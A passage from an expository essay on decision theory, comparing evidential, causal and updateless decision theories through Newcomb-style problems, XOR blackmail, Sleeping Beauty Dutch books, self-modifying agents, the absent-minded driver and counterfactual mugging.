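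The two theories disagree about this offer only if it comes after the predictor has filled the boxes and before the agent has looked:

| When she can bind herself to one box | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Accepts | Accepts |
| After the forecast, before looking | Refuses | Accepts |
| After looking | Refuses | Refuses |

A follower of EDT who looks in the box learns what it contains. She knows beforehand that she will then want both boxes, whether she finds a million or nothing.

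Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold. If she can't see the contents, taking one box is still good evidence that it contains a million, so she takes only one. They find this alarming because economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects information to leave her worse off. But that result, like the proof that the best plan stays best, assumes that the probabilities don't depend on what the agent will do.

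Nobody gains directly from her change of mind. The predictor keeps its million, though someone could charge her nearly $979,000 for a blindfold. Arntzenius doesn't count the missing million against her. He calls people insane if they look and still leave the extra money behind, and he thinks their riches are no evidence that they are rational. These people choose correctly according to theories on which an agent should follow the policy that looked best before she saw anything.

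Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Parfit's hitchhiker faces the same problem, with the rescue in place of the million and the driver's fee in place of the $1,000. EDT, like CDT, tells the hitchhiker not to pay once she is home. Many people think that she should pay but that the agent with the transparent boxes should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the difference comes from the vividness of the desert or the sense that she would be betraying her rescuer, and they distrust intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told.

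### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky devised *Newcomb's Soda* as a converse of Newcomb's problem. A clinical trial randomly gives half its subjects Chocolate Soda and half Vanilla Soda, and nobody can tell which is which. Each soda creates an unconscious desire for ice cream of the same flavour. Every subject then picks chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Subjects who drank Chocolate Soda later receive $1,000,000, and subjects who eat vanilla ice cream receive $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who picked each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

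A commitment made before drinking is no evidence about which soda the agent will get, but a choice made afterwards is. The evidential formula therefore gives different values at the two times:

| | Commits before drinking | Chooses after drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate ice cream | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Vanilla ice cream | $501,000 | $101,000 |

A follower of EDT would pay up to $1,000 to commit herself to vanilla. Without that commitment, she picks chocolate and ends up $1,000 poorer than if she had picked vanilla, whichever soda she drank. A follower of CDT plans to pick vanilla and does so.

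She has learned nothing in the meantime about which soda she drank. She knows she has now drunk it, but she always knew she would. A trader could still profit from her. Before the trial, he could sell her a commitment to vanilla for $500. After the drink, he could sell her a release for much more, provided she regards buying the release as a sign that she drank Chocolate Soda. If she foresaw this, she could refuse the first offer, but without a commitment she would still miss out on the $1,000.

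Some evidentialists would deny that she picks chocolate at all. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) examines their argument, the *tickle defence*. Suppose the Chocolate Soda made her little finger tickle. She would then know which soda she had drunk before she chose, so her choice would add no evidence and EDT would recommend vanilla. Yudkowsky rules out anything so noticeable by making the desire unconscious. But Ellery Eells argued that a reflective agent always has a substitute for the tickle, which is her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. If a hidden cause can influence a rational choice only through these, then once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the cause.

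This argument has some merit. If followers of EDT all ate chocolate ice cream whichever soda they had drunk, only half of them would have drunk Chocolate Soda, and the 90% figure would not apply to them. But Brian Skyrms showed that an agent's deliberation may not get as far as Eells needs. While she is undecided, her choice still seems informative, so she leans towards the option that would be better news. As she becomes surer of what she will do, the choice seems less informative and the attraction weakens, so her deliberation can stall before she is sure what she will do.

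Huttegger offers models of deliberation that avoid this obstacle, but he accepts that EDT and CDT can still disagree when an agent expects not to be fully effective. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) objects that his reconciliation needs further, questionable assumptions. According to Yudkowsky, supporters of the defence believe that it recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so a one-boxing evidentialist who uses it to gain the $1,000 here may have to give up the million in Newcomb's problem.

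### XOR blackmail

In *XOR blackmail*, someone does profit directly from the follower of EDT, and does so without lying. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", because the blackmailer writes only if exactly one of two statements is true. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) has a closely related case under the name "evidential blackmail". An artificial agent that trades shares gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has access to the agent's source code. Suppose the researcher also knows whether there is a scandal, predicts the agent perfectly, and sends it a letter asking for $1 million if and only if exactly one of these is true:

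- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- There is a scandal, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The agent knows this rule and receives the letter. There is then a scandal if and only if the agent refuses to pay. EDT therefore recommends paying $1 million, since refusing would be evidence of a $150 million loss. CDT recommends refusing, because the payment can't affect whether there is a scandal.

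| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes, agent loses $1 million | No letter, agent loses $150 million | $1,596,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, no loss | Letter comes, agent loses $150 million | $600,000 |

The agent has the same number of scandals whether its policy is to pay or to refuse, but paying costs it an extra $996,000 on average, all of which goes to the researcher. A follower of EDT can work this out before any letter comes, because its policy is not yet evidence about the scandal. It would then pay up to $996,000 to bind itself to refuse. If it has not bound itself, it pays the researcher once it learns from the letter that exactly one of the two statements is true.

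Yudkowsky and Soares hold that EDT recommends paying even if the agent knows itself perfectly. The tickle defence was designed for cases where a hidden cause influences both the act and the state. Here the scandal and the agent's decision become linked because both affect whether the letter comes, not because they have a common cause. An agent that is almost sure it will pay must still think that, if it refused, the researcher would have foreseen the refusal and written because of a scandal.

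### A sure loss for Sleeping Beauty

The researcher earns money on average, but a bookmaker can make the profit certain with a *Dutch book*, a set of offers, each acceptable to the agent when she receives it, that together guarantee her a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) constructs one by adapting the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes during an experiment without remembering whether she has woken before. In this version, Beauty wakes on Monday and on Tuesday and can see only the colour of her room. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

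On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin lands "opposite".

| | Coin says "grey" | Coin says "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets on waking | −24 | +9 twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth 1 on average, so she accepts it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three equally likely possibilities fit what she sees, and the coin says "opposite" in two of them. White and black are symmetrical in the experiment, so accepting now is evidence that she also accepts in a black room. By the evidential formula, accepting is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. A follower of CDT counts only the current bet, which is worth 2/3 × 33 − 24 = −2, so he declines.

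On Sunday, Beauty would have planned to decline as well, since always accepting on waking has an expected value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. Conitzer attributes her change of mind to a biased selection of cases. The white room rules out a black room followed by a grey one, the only case where accepting in a black room loses money. His argument requires her choice in one room to be evidence about her choice in a room of another colour, which an evidentialist could dispute.

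*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) combines a new set of bets with an older one by Christopher Hitchcock to argue that followers of CDT are also exploitable in such experiments, on either of the standard views about what Beauty should believe. Schwarz replies in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* that such losses need not show irrationality. In the set-up he considers, each follower of CDT loses because her partner in the game also follows CDT, and she would do even worse by changing her own choice.

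### Losing and gaining evidential control

A follower of EDT can defend her changes of mind by saying that her choices are evidence of different things at different times. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that an agent's decision in the ordinary Newcomb problem gives information about her decision rule, and so about the prediction and her payoff. Once she can see what is in the box, her decision gives her no more information about its contents. She has lost what one might call *evidential control* over the box. If acts should be judged by their news value, she should judge them differently when that value changes.

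Causal decision theorists can't easily dismiss this defence, because they make a parallel one for the two-boxer who would have bound himself before the forecast. Yudkowsky uses Newcomb's Soda to make the comparison. Someone who eats vanilla ice cream gets the same payoff whether she committed to it earlier or picked it at the last moment. If payoff is what matters, a change in news value no more excuses her change of mind than a change in causal influence excuses the two-boxer's. A causal decision theorist may answer that influence matters and news doesn't, but he is then assuming CDT rather than using consistency as a neutral test.

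Desire Reflection is meant to separate the two defences. The two-boxer changes his mind about binding himself because his chance to influence the predictor has passed, whereas the follower of EDT changes her mind because of what she sees, even though she knew she would do so whatever she saw. Yet she can deny that she is ignoring a better-informed adviser. A friend who had looked in the box would recommend taking both boxes whatever he saw, so his advice wouldn't tell her whether the million was there. On her present evidence, it is much more likely to be there if she takes one box. To reject this answer, her critic has to hold the contents of the box fixed when comparing her options, which one-boxers refuse to do.

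The defence is less persuasive in Newcomb's Soda and XOR blackmail, where the agent gains evidential control. In XOR blackmail, a policy of refusing is no evidence about the scandal before the letter comes, but refusing after it comes is strong evidence of a scandal. The evidentialist can say that refusing was the best plan before the letter and that paying is the best act after it. This is consistent with EDT, which never implied that paying would prevent a scandal. But paying is evidence against a scandal only because of the researcher's rule for sending letters, and the agent would have paid up to $996,000 beforehand to avoid acting on that evidence.

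## Would an agent keep its own decision procedure?

A follower of CDT will pay to commit herself to taking one box before the forecast, and a follower of EDT will pay for a blindfold when the boxes are transparent. Each purchase deals with only one problem. An agent who expects many such problems might do better to change the decision procedure that makes her want these restraints. A computer program could do this by rewriting its own code, and a person could do something similar by adopting a different decision theory.

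### Wishing for a different algorithm

Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. She compares the algorithms using her current one, so an algorithm that fails this test fails by its own standards. It fails even if she cannot change it, as when a two-boxer thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets not being a one-boxer.

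He argues that every dynamically inconsistent agent also fails this test. Suppose that at 7 a.m. an agent would choose act A for 9 a.m., but at 8 a.m. she would choose act B, although she has learned nothing in between. One act has a better outcome than the other, and the outcomes do not depend on when she decides. If she considers the whole problem at 6 a.m., she will want a different algorithm whichever act is better. If A is better, she will want one that still chooses A at 8, and if B is better, she will want one that already chooses B at 7.

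The argument assumes the agent looks ahead. Hammond's naive drug user doesn't foresee her change of mind, so when she starts, she doesn't wish to be different. The argument also fits Strotz's heiress less well. In year 1 she would like her later self to keep to the original division of the money, so she fails the test, but she wants to change her later tastes rather than her rule for pursuing them.

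*Reflective stability* is a stronger condition. A property of decision procedures is reflectively stable if agents who have it approve only successors who also have it. Consider an agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 10. It can approve a successor with the same rule, which it values at 12, so it need not want to change. But it can also approve a successor that always maximises, which it values at 20, so the rule may not be passed on. An agent whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible will ordinarily reject a successor with any other aim, because that successor would make fewer paperclips, so its aim is stable as well as consistent.

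### What a follower of CDT becomes

Suppose a follower of CDT can rewrite her algorithm at 7:00, just before a predictor scans her. She will want to add an exception that makes her take one box in Newcomb's problem, for the same reason that she would pay to bind herself. She might prefer some third algorithm to both, but she fails the test if she prefers any alternative to her current algorithm.

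Yudkowsky thinks that she would adopt a completely general exception and act as an ideal one-boxer would whenever other people respond to what she would decide. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues instead that she would rewrite herself to do, from then on, whatever looks best by a causal calculation made at the moment of rewriting. Arbital's article *Son of CDT* calls the resulting agent by that name. This successor takes one box if the predictor scanned it after its creation, but takes both if the predictor scanned the original agent and worked out what she would turn into.

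It may seem that she has no motive for treating the early scan differently, since a good predictor will foresee whatever she writes. But she does have one, worth $1,000. Suppose she will face two Newcomb problems. One predictor scanned her at 6:59 and the other will scan her at 7:01, and each is 99% accurate about what she will finally do, rewriting included. Let q be her credence that the first predictor has filled its box. At 7:00 she values her options as follows:

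| What she turns into | Problem with the 6:59 scan | Problem with the 7:01 scan |
|---|---|---|
| An unchanged follower of CDT | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| An agent who one-boxes only after the later scan | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $990,000 |
| An agent who one-boxes after either scan | $1,000,000q | $990,000 |

The middle option is best whatever the value of q. She uses the same q in every row because nothing she writes at 7:00 can affect a scan at 6:59. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend functional decision theory, object to this kind of reasoning because it has her imagine that a reliable predictor fails exactly when she makes her present decision. The average winnings support their complaint:

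| Agent | 6:59 scan | 7:01 scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged follower of CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| One-boxes only after the later scan | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-boxes after either scan | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The successor does far better than its parent but ends up $979,000 behind an agent who one-boxes in both problems. Unlike its parent, it would keep its own decision procedure. It makes every later calculation as if it were still 7:00, and according to Arbital, any further agents it creates will also treat 7:00 as special. An agent can therefore pass the test and still foreseeably end up much poorer than one who decides differently.

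*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses a prisoner's dilemma to show that whether a CDT agent rewrites itself can depend on when it gets the chance. Someone will copy the agent and make it play against the copy. The agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it will become a cooperator, since the copy will then be one too. If the chance comes just after the copying, it will refuse, even though its preferences are the same, because it now regards the other player's choice as independent of its own.

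Anyone who kept the agent's old code can create a new early-scan problem, even long after the agent has rewritten itself. In the paper's *retro blackmail* case, a researcher obtains the original code of an artificial agent that trades shares. The agent then has a chance to rewrite itself, after which the researcher decides whether to release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

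An agent bound to refuse to pay would never face the virus. But a CDT agent will not bind itself to refuse, because it thinks the researcher's forecast depends on old code that it can no longer influence. If it is sure that this code leads to paying, it expects the virus whatever it does now, and so expects refusing to cost $50 million more than paying. By the paper's calculation, the agent might pay $49 million to stop someone from making it refuse.

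### Does lost influence excuse the change of mind?

Causal decision theorists defend the two-boxer's change of attitude on the grounds that she can no longer influence the forecast. They argue that deciding early to take one box has different consequences from deciding late, so she can consistently welcome the early decision and reject the late one.

Yudkowsky replies, as he does to the evidentialist in Newcomb's Soda, that only a difference in what the agent receives would excuse her. He calls a problem *time-invariant* if an agent who performs a given act at a given time gets the same outcome no matter when she decided on it. If a problem is not time-invariant, paying to decide early can be sensible. McClennen's game may be an example, because Row can see a public commitment but might not foresee a choice that Column makes on the spot. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees late decisions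 as well as early ones, so people who settle on one box at the last moment get the million just as often as people who bound themselves a week ago. Yudkowsky therefore sees no good reason to pay to bind oneself.

A two-boxer will say that the early deciders bring about the million, while the late ones only receive it. Yudkowsky accepts that this repeats the original disagreement. He tries to get past it by asking what a follower of CDT would care about when choosing between algorithms beforehand. If two algorithms always led to the same acts and payoffs, she would value them equally, even if one decided at 7 and the other at 8. Whether the later decision had any causal influence would not matter to her unless she valued such influence for its own sake.

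This shows that she wants to become a one-boxer, and only for the money, but it doesn't show that she makes a mistake at 8, when she applies her rule to what she can still affect. Someone who accepts Parfit's view of the drugged man can agree with every step and still say that she had good reason to acquire a disposition to choose badly.

James Joyce concedes that a two-boxer, whom he calls Rachel, may wish she were the type of person who leaves the $1,000 behind, since she would have been better off. He says she is wishing for such people's options, not approving their choice. A smoker whose lesion causes both her smoking and her cancer wishes she had no lesion, but she doesn't wish she decided differently, because giving up cigarettes wouldn't remove it. Yudkowsky points out that Rachel's wish, by contrast, is only about her decision, since she would be happy to belong to any type that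 took one box.

That seems to be an accurate description of what Rachel wants, and it distinguishes her from the smoker. It is still an open question whether wanting a different procedure is a sign that something is wrong with her current one, and Yudkowsky himself thinks that sometimes it isn't.

### The Alphabetical Box

Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence that can read an agent's thoughts as she has them threatens to kill her daughter unless she chooses the box whose label comes first in the alphabet, and chooses it for that reason. Taking box A to save her daughter does not satisfy the demand, because she would still be choosing based on consequences.

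A human parent might well be unable to comply. But an agent who could edit her own code could add a rule, active for one hour on a particular day, to take the alphabetically first box without working out the consequences. She would do so because the edit maximises expected utility. Yudkowsky does not think this counts against that principle, and he would think less of any algorithm that didn't recommend the edit. In a milder version, a predictor puts a million in box A if it expects the agent to choose by alphabetical order. People who alphabetise would then get rich, but it would be odd to call alphabetising rational for that reason.

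So an agent can fail the test through no fault in her reasoning, and she can also pass it without any merit. A two-boxer might be so proud of thinking causally that she wouldn't give it up for any sum of money. She would turn down the chance to rewrite herself and have no regrets. Yudkowsky calls her consistency trivial because it comes from the value she places on the procedure, not from anything it achieves. An agent who chooses everything alphabetically, including decision theories, also passes if he knows of no theory that comes before "alphabetical". Yudkowsky therefore applies the test only to agents who value an algorithm for its results.

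Yudkowsky thinks philosophers risk a similar triviality when they reject a theory because its advice sounds absurd. Gibbard and Harper had called it absurd to leave the extra $1,000 behind when the million is in plain view. He compares them to Abby, whose brain has a fault that makes her choose alphabetically whenever she has exactly four options. Among four lotteries, she picks an 8% chance of $100 over a 90% chance of $10,000, because "eight" comes before "ninety", "ten" and "fifty". Any other choice feels absurd to her. If she judged every new theory by that feeling, she would never get rid of the fault.

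The comparison is a fair warning against relying on a sense of absurdity alone. But Gibbard and Harper can give a reason for their verdict that Abby can't give for hers. Anyone who can see both piles of money gets $1,000 more by taking both, whether or not that feels sensible.

### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky restricts the test to *decision-determined* problems to exclude cases like the Alphabetical Box. In a decision-determined problem, the payoffs depend on the agent only through what she decides, or would decide, at choices she actually faces. In Newcomb's problem, they depend on her decision twice, when the predictor fills the box and when she takes her winnings. Chance can also play a part, so a version with a predictor that is right 90% of the time qualifies if the predictor's accuracy doesn't depend on how people reason. Nozick's original version doesn't qualify. His predictor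 leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to choose by tossing a coin, so someone who takes one box after a toss does worse than someone who takes it after reflection.

Even if everyone who made the same choice has fared the same, the outcome may not depend on the choice alone. Suppose vaccine A makes everybody ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day. If only people with the first genotype have ever tried B, the outcome will appear from the records to depend on the choice alone. Yet a well-informed person with the second genotype should choose B.

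Yudkowsky then introduces an imaginary agent called Gloria, who knows the average payoff of every decision in a decision-determined problem and always makes the decision with the highest. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box, as a follower of CDT would have bound herself to do if warned in advance. Gloria does so even if she first hears of the problem after the predictor has left.

Gloria is defined so that nobody can do better on average in such a problem, so she has no reason to wish she were different. She is more a benchmark than a theory, because the definition doesn't explain how she gets her knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks her choices may be close to common sense. He gave Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Soda to four friends who hadn't seen the first before. Three took one box, and all four chose vanilla ice cream. Three therefore agreed with Gloria on both problems, which neither EDT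 nor CDT does. Four friends are too few to show much about people in general.

Causal decision theorists can restrict the test further. In an *action-determined* problem, the payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky accepts that no agent outperforms a follower of CDT in these problems and that she has no wish to change. Whether she passes therefore depends on which restriction one adopts:

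| Problems that count | Newcomb's problem | Alphabetical Box | Who passes, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-determined | Included | Excluded | Gloria |
| Action-determined | Excluded | Excluded | Gloria and followers of CDT |

The test would be circular if we chose the wider class of problems because CDT fails in it, or the narrower class because CDT passes. Yudkowsky looks to Parfit's hitchhiker for an independent reason to choose the wider class. The driver would spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue a traveller who will pay him $100, and would leave behind one who won't, without judging whether either is rational. People can read each other to some extent, so problems outside the narrow class arise in ordinary life. Yudkowsky argues that even a 0.0001 dependence on what the agent would decide makes CDT's calculation slightly wrong.

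One could reply that real people mostly judge others by their record, so a follower of CDT has a reason to pay today because paying would cause other drivers to stop for her in future. But she has this reason only if her record is all they use and she expects further dealings. If she knows there will be exactly five rounds of Newcomb's problem, she has no reason to take only one box in the fifth. A predictor who understands this will leave the opaque box empty in that round whatever she does in the fourth, so she has no reason to take only one box in the fourth either, and so on back to the first.

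The appeal to real life makes it harder to defend the narrow class of problems, but it doesn't quite support the class Yudkowsky proposes. He admits that some people may blush more than others because of how they reason, or because they are mistaken about their own honesty. A real driver's decision would then depend on more than what the traveller would do. He concludes only that CDT is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes real ones, and says he hasn't shown it to be irrational.

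There is also more than one way to repair an agent who wants to be different. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests that an engineer who wanted an agent to prosper could leave CDT in place and change what the agent cares about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone serve one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose the woman minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own:

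| Total years in prison | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 | 10 |
| She confesses | 10 | 10 |

Staying silent is now never worse and sometimes better, so CDT recommends it. Similarly, an agent who is proud enough would refuse to pay a blackmailer. So a selfish follower of CDT who wishes she were different might want a new rule or new values, and we can't tell from her wish which of the two is at fault. Schwarz accepts that his caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

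### A problem for every theory

Even a restriction that everyone accepted might leave no theory that always passes. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to construct a problem that defeats any given theory X. An agent may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise it holds $2,000. The agent knows all this.

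| What X permits | Opaque box | A follower of X gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two cases, the follower of X always does worse than a rival who takes the other box. In the third, she may do worse. Adding an exception to X for this problem creates a new theory, and one can construct a new problem for that theory in the same way.

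It is hard to dismiss the problem as unfair. The contents of the opaque box depend on what X recommends, not on who is choosing, so everyone faces the same boxes. The two-boxer's usual complaint that one-boxers had better options therefore doesn't apply. Whoever sets up the boxes only needs to work out what X recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to use X. They don't need to predict the agent or know which theory she follows. The problem even seems to be action-determined on Yudkowsky's definitions.

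The recipe also shows how much Gloria's record depends on her knowledge. Let X be her way of deciding. If she knew that the opaque box held $2,000, she would take it, but then X would permit taking it and the box would be empty. If she knew that it was empty, she would take the transparent box, but then the opaque one would hold $2,000. Acting on either belief would make it false, so she cannot know what the opaque box holds. The claim that nobody can beat her holds only in problems where she can have the knowledge that Yudkowsky gives her.

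Choosing at random may not help either. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) proves a related result in which Emma tries to predict which of n boxes Dan will choose. She is sure that a predictor knows her credences and has arranged for the right box to be the lowest-numbered one that she thinks Dan has at most a 1/n chance of choosing. She must then think that Dan's chance of choosing a wrong box is at least 1 − 1/n, or 90% with ten boxes.

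Skalse considers two defences of X. The first is that its followers and their rivals face different problems. Their surroundings and observations are the same, but if they know which theories they follow, they expect to do and find different things. However, this defence would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem, as Ahmed's similar complaint against Wells would. The second is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But the rival who takes the opaque box doesn't seem to be wrong, so what is rational would depend on which theory one already follows.

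Skalse's result applies to CDT and all its rivals, so it doesn't help CDT against them. If the problem is fair, a follower of any theory who foresaw it would have reason to want a different procedure, at least for that occasion. So a single case of reflective inconsistency, even in a fair problem, isn't enough to refute a theory.

### Putting a value on an algorithm

The natural next step would be to compare theories over all the problems an agent might meet. Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that he had never seen a formal framework for calculating the expected utility of different decision algorithms, and that one could demonstrate reflective inconsistency only in particular cases. It is easy enough to write down a formula for the value of an algorithm D:

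V(D) = Σᵢ P(problem i) × (average payoff of D in problem i)

The first difficulty is that the ranking depends on how likely each problem is. Suppose some predictors run the ordinary Newcomb problem with 99% accuracy, and others put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for followers of CDT, whatever they choose. With the first kind, a one-boxing theory leads by $979,000. With the second, CDT leads by $1,000,000 if everyone takes both boxes, as they should. The one-boxing theory comes out ahead overall only if the first kind makes up more than about 50.5% of the predictors. Excluding the second kind as unfair removes the difficulty here, but it relies on the disputed restriction to fair problems.

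A deeper difficulty is how to calculate the payoffs. In the problem with the 6:59 scan, one-boxing was worth $1,000,000q by the causal calculation and $990,000 by the record of average winnings. Choosing between these figures means deciding whether to let the earlier forecast vary with the algorithm, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about. A theory that lets it vary has to explain what it means to suppose that a fixed algorithm gives an output other than its actual one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* reported in 2015 that no fully satisfactory account of such suppositions existed.

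Some agents can't approve a successor even when they want it to be exactly like themselves. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in some formal system, that the act is safe, and is considering building a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. It can't check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it needs a general proof that whatever the system proves to be safe really is safe. Löb's theorem (1955) implies that a system containing ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. So if the agent could prove the general principle, it could also prove that every act was safe, including the harmful ones. It may be able to approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor would face the same problem, so each generation would have to use a weaker system than the one before.

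## Choosing whole policies in advance

The CDT agent who rewrites herself at 7:00 makes every later decision as if it were still 7:00. Under several other theories, an agent chooses the policy that looks best from an even earlier viewpoint, before she has observed anything, and then does whatever it specifies. She doesn't need to bind herself, because she already follows the plan she would have bound herself to. The drawback is that she must sometimes take an action that she can plainly see will leave her worse off.

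### The absent-minded driver

An agent can want to drop her plan even when nobody predicts her, her tastes stay the same and she learns nothing unexpected. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

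He can't plan to do different things at the two exits. Always turning off gets him 0, and always driving on gets him 1. But he can do better by leaving it to chance. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This has derivative 4 − 6p, so it is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

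He sets off with this plan and comes to an exit, as he knew he would. If he made the trip many times, he would reach the first exit every time and the second two times in three, so three-fifths of the exits he came to would be first exits. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore give him a credence of 3/5 that this is the first. Suppose he now reconsiders p, and expects to use the new value at any later exit too. He values each p at

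3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

Driving on with his planned probability of 2/3 is worth 1.6 by this formula, but a probability of 1/3 is worth 1.8, the highest possible. So he wants to turn off more often than he planned, although a driver who always used 1/3 would average only 1 a trip. The best plan therefore fails the test of consistency, because he would want to revise it on the road. The only plan that passes is to drive on with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 in advance, less than the best plan.

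His formula counts his choice at the second exit twice, once in the value 4p − 3p² and again in the other term. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the conflict disappears if he chooses only for the exit in front of him and assumes he will drive on with probability 2/3 at the other. Turning off is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to drop the plan. They prove that the best plan always passes this narrower check, but inferior plans can pass too. In another of their examples, someone who forgets her first move can get stuck with a poor pair of moves because changing either one alone doesn't help.

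*The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply to Piccione and Rubinstein's article, accepts that the man has different things to consider at the bar and on the road, but denies that there is any paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein took no firm view, though they thought it obvious that he should commit to the best plan if he could. They also suggested that expected utility might not apply on the road, because "being at the second exit" depends on his own choice at the first and so is not a state in Savage's sense.

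The narrower check works for the driver because he can randomise. *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) describes a case where the agent can't. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy may press a green button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for each copy that presses. All three will do the same thing, so pressing leaves the agent $997 better off. But a copy that takes the other two choices as given won't press, because if the others press, not pressing saves $1, and if they don't, pressing costs $1 and wins nothing. To get the $997, the agent has to choose for all three copies at once.

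### Counterfactual mugging

The driver may pass both exits on the same trip, but in *counterfactual mugging* the agent sees only one outcome of a fair coin toss. If the coin lands tails, a predictor asks her for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it expects that she would have paid after tails. The agent knows the rules, and the coin has landed tails.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
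|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

These figures are for a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability a, the expected value in advance is 5,000a − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − a) for refusing, so paying is the better policy when a is above 0.505.

Before the forecast and the toss, followers of CDT and EDT would both spend up to $4,950 to bind themselves to pay if the coin lands tails. Once they have seen tails, both refuse to pay. Paying can't cause the predictor to hand over $10,000, and it isn't evidence that the agent will get the money, because she has seen how the coin landed.

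The proof that the best plan stays best doesn't apply here, because her payoff after heads depends on what her policy tells her to do after tails. The transparent boxes case had a similar dependence, but people who leave the $1,000 there usually get a million. Someone who pays the mugger knows she will get nothing for her $100. She might compare the payment to an insurance premium in a year when her house didn't burn down, except that an insurer collects the premium before anyone knows whether there will be a fire.

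### Updateless and cohesive decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, in an online post called "Towards a New Decision Theory". As a procedure for choosing policies, it has four steps:

1. Take the credences in possible worlds that the agent had before any observation, and keep them fixed.
2. List her policies, each of which assigns an act to everything she might observe.
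3. For each policy, work out how every possible world would go if she had that policy and if anyone who computed her choices got the same results. Average the utilities using the fixed credences.
4. Pick the policy with the highest average, and do whatever it assigns to what she actually observes.

The agent picks the policy f that maximises the sum over worlds w of P(w) × U(w, f). Her payoff in a world can now depend on the whole of f, whereas in the classical proof it depended only on f(E), the act that f assigns to her observation E in that world.

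An agent who chooses her whole policy in advance uses her observations to look up what to do, but never to change the weights of the worlds. In the medical example from the classical proof, this makes no difference, because nothing in one cell depends on what she would do in the other. She accepts treatment after a positive test, as an agent who updates would. In counterfactual mugging, she still gives heads a weight of 1/2 after seeing tails, and she pays.

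A UDT agent carries out the plan she would have chosen in advance because she makes the same calculation at every stage. If her payoffs depend only on her policy, she also has no wish to rewrite herself, since a rewrite would only give her another policy and she already follows the one she ranks highest. So UDT passes both tests by design, at least outside problems like Skalse's. Someone who doubts that the tests measure rationality won't count this in UDT's favor.

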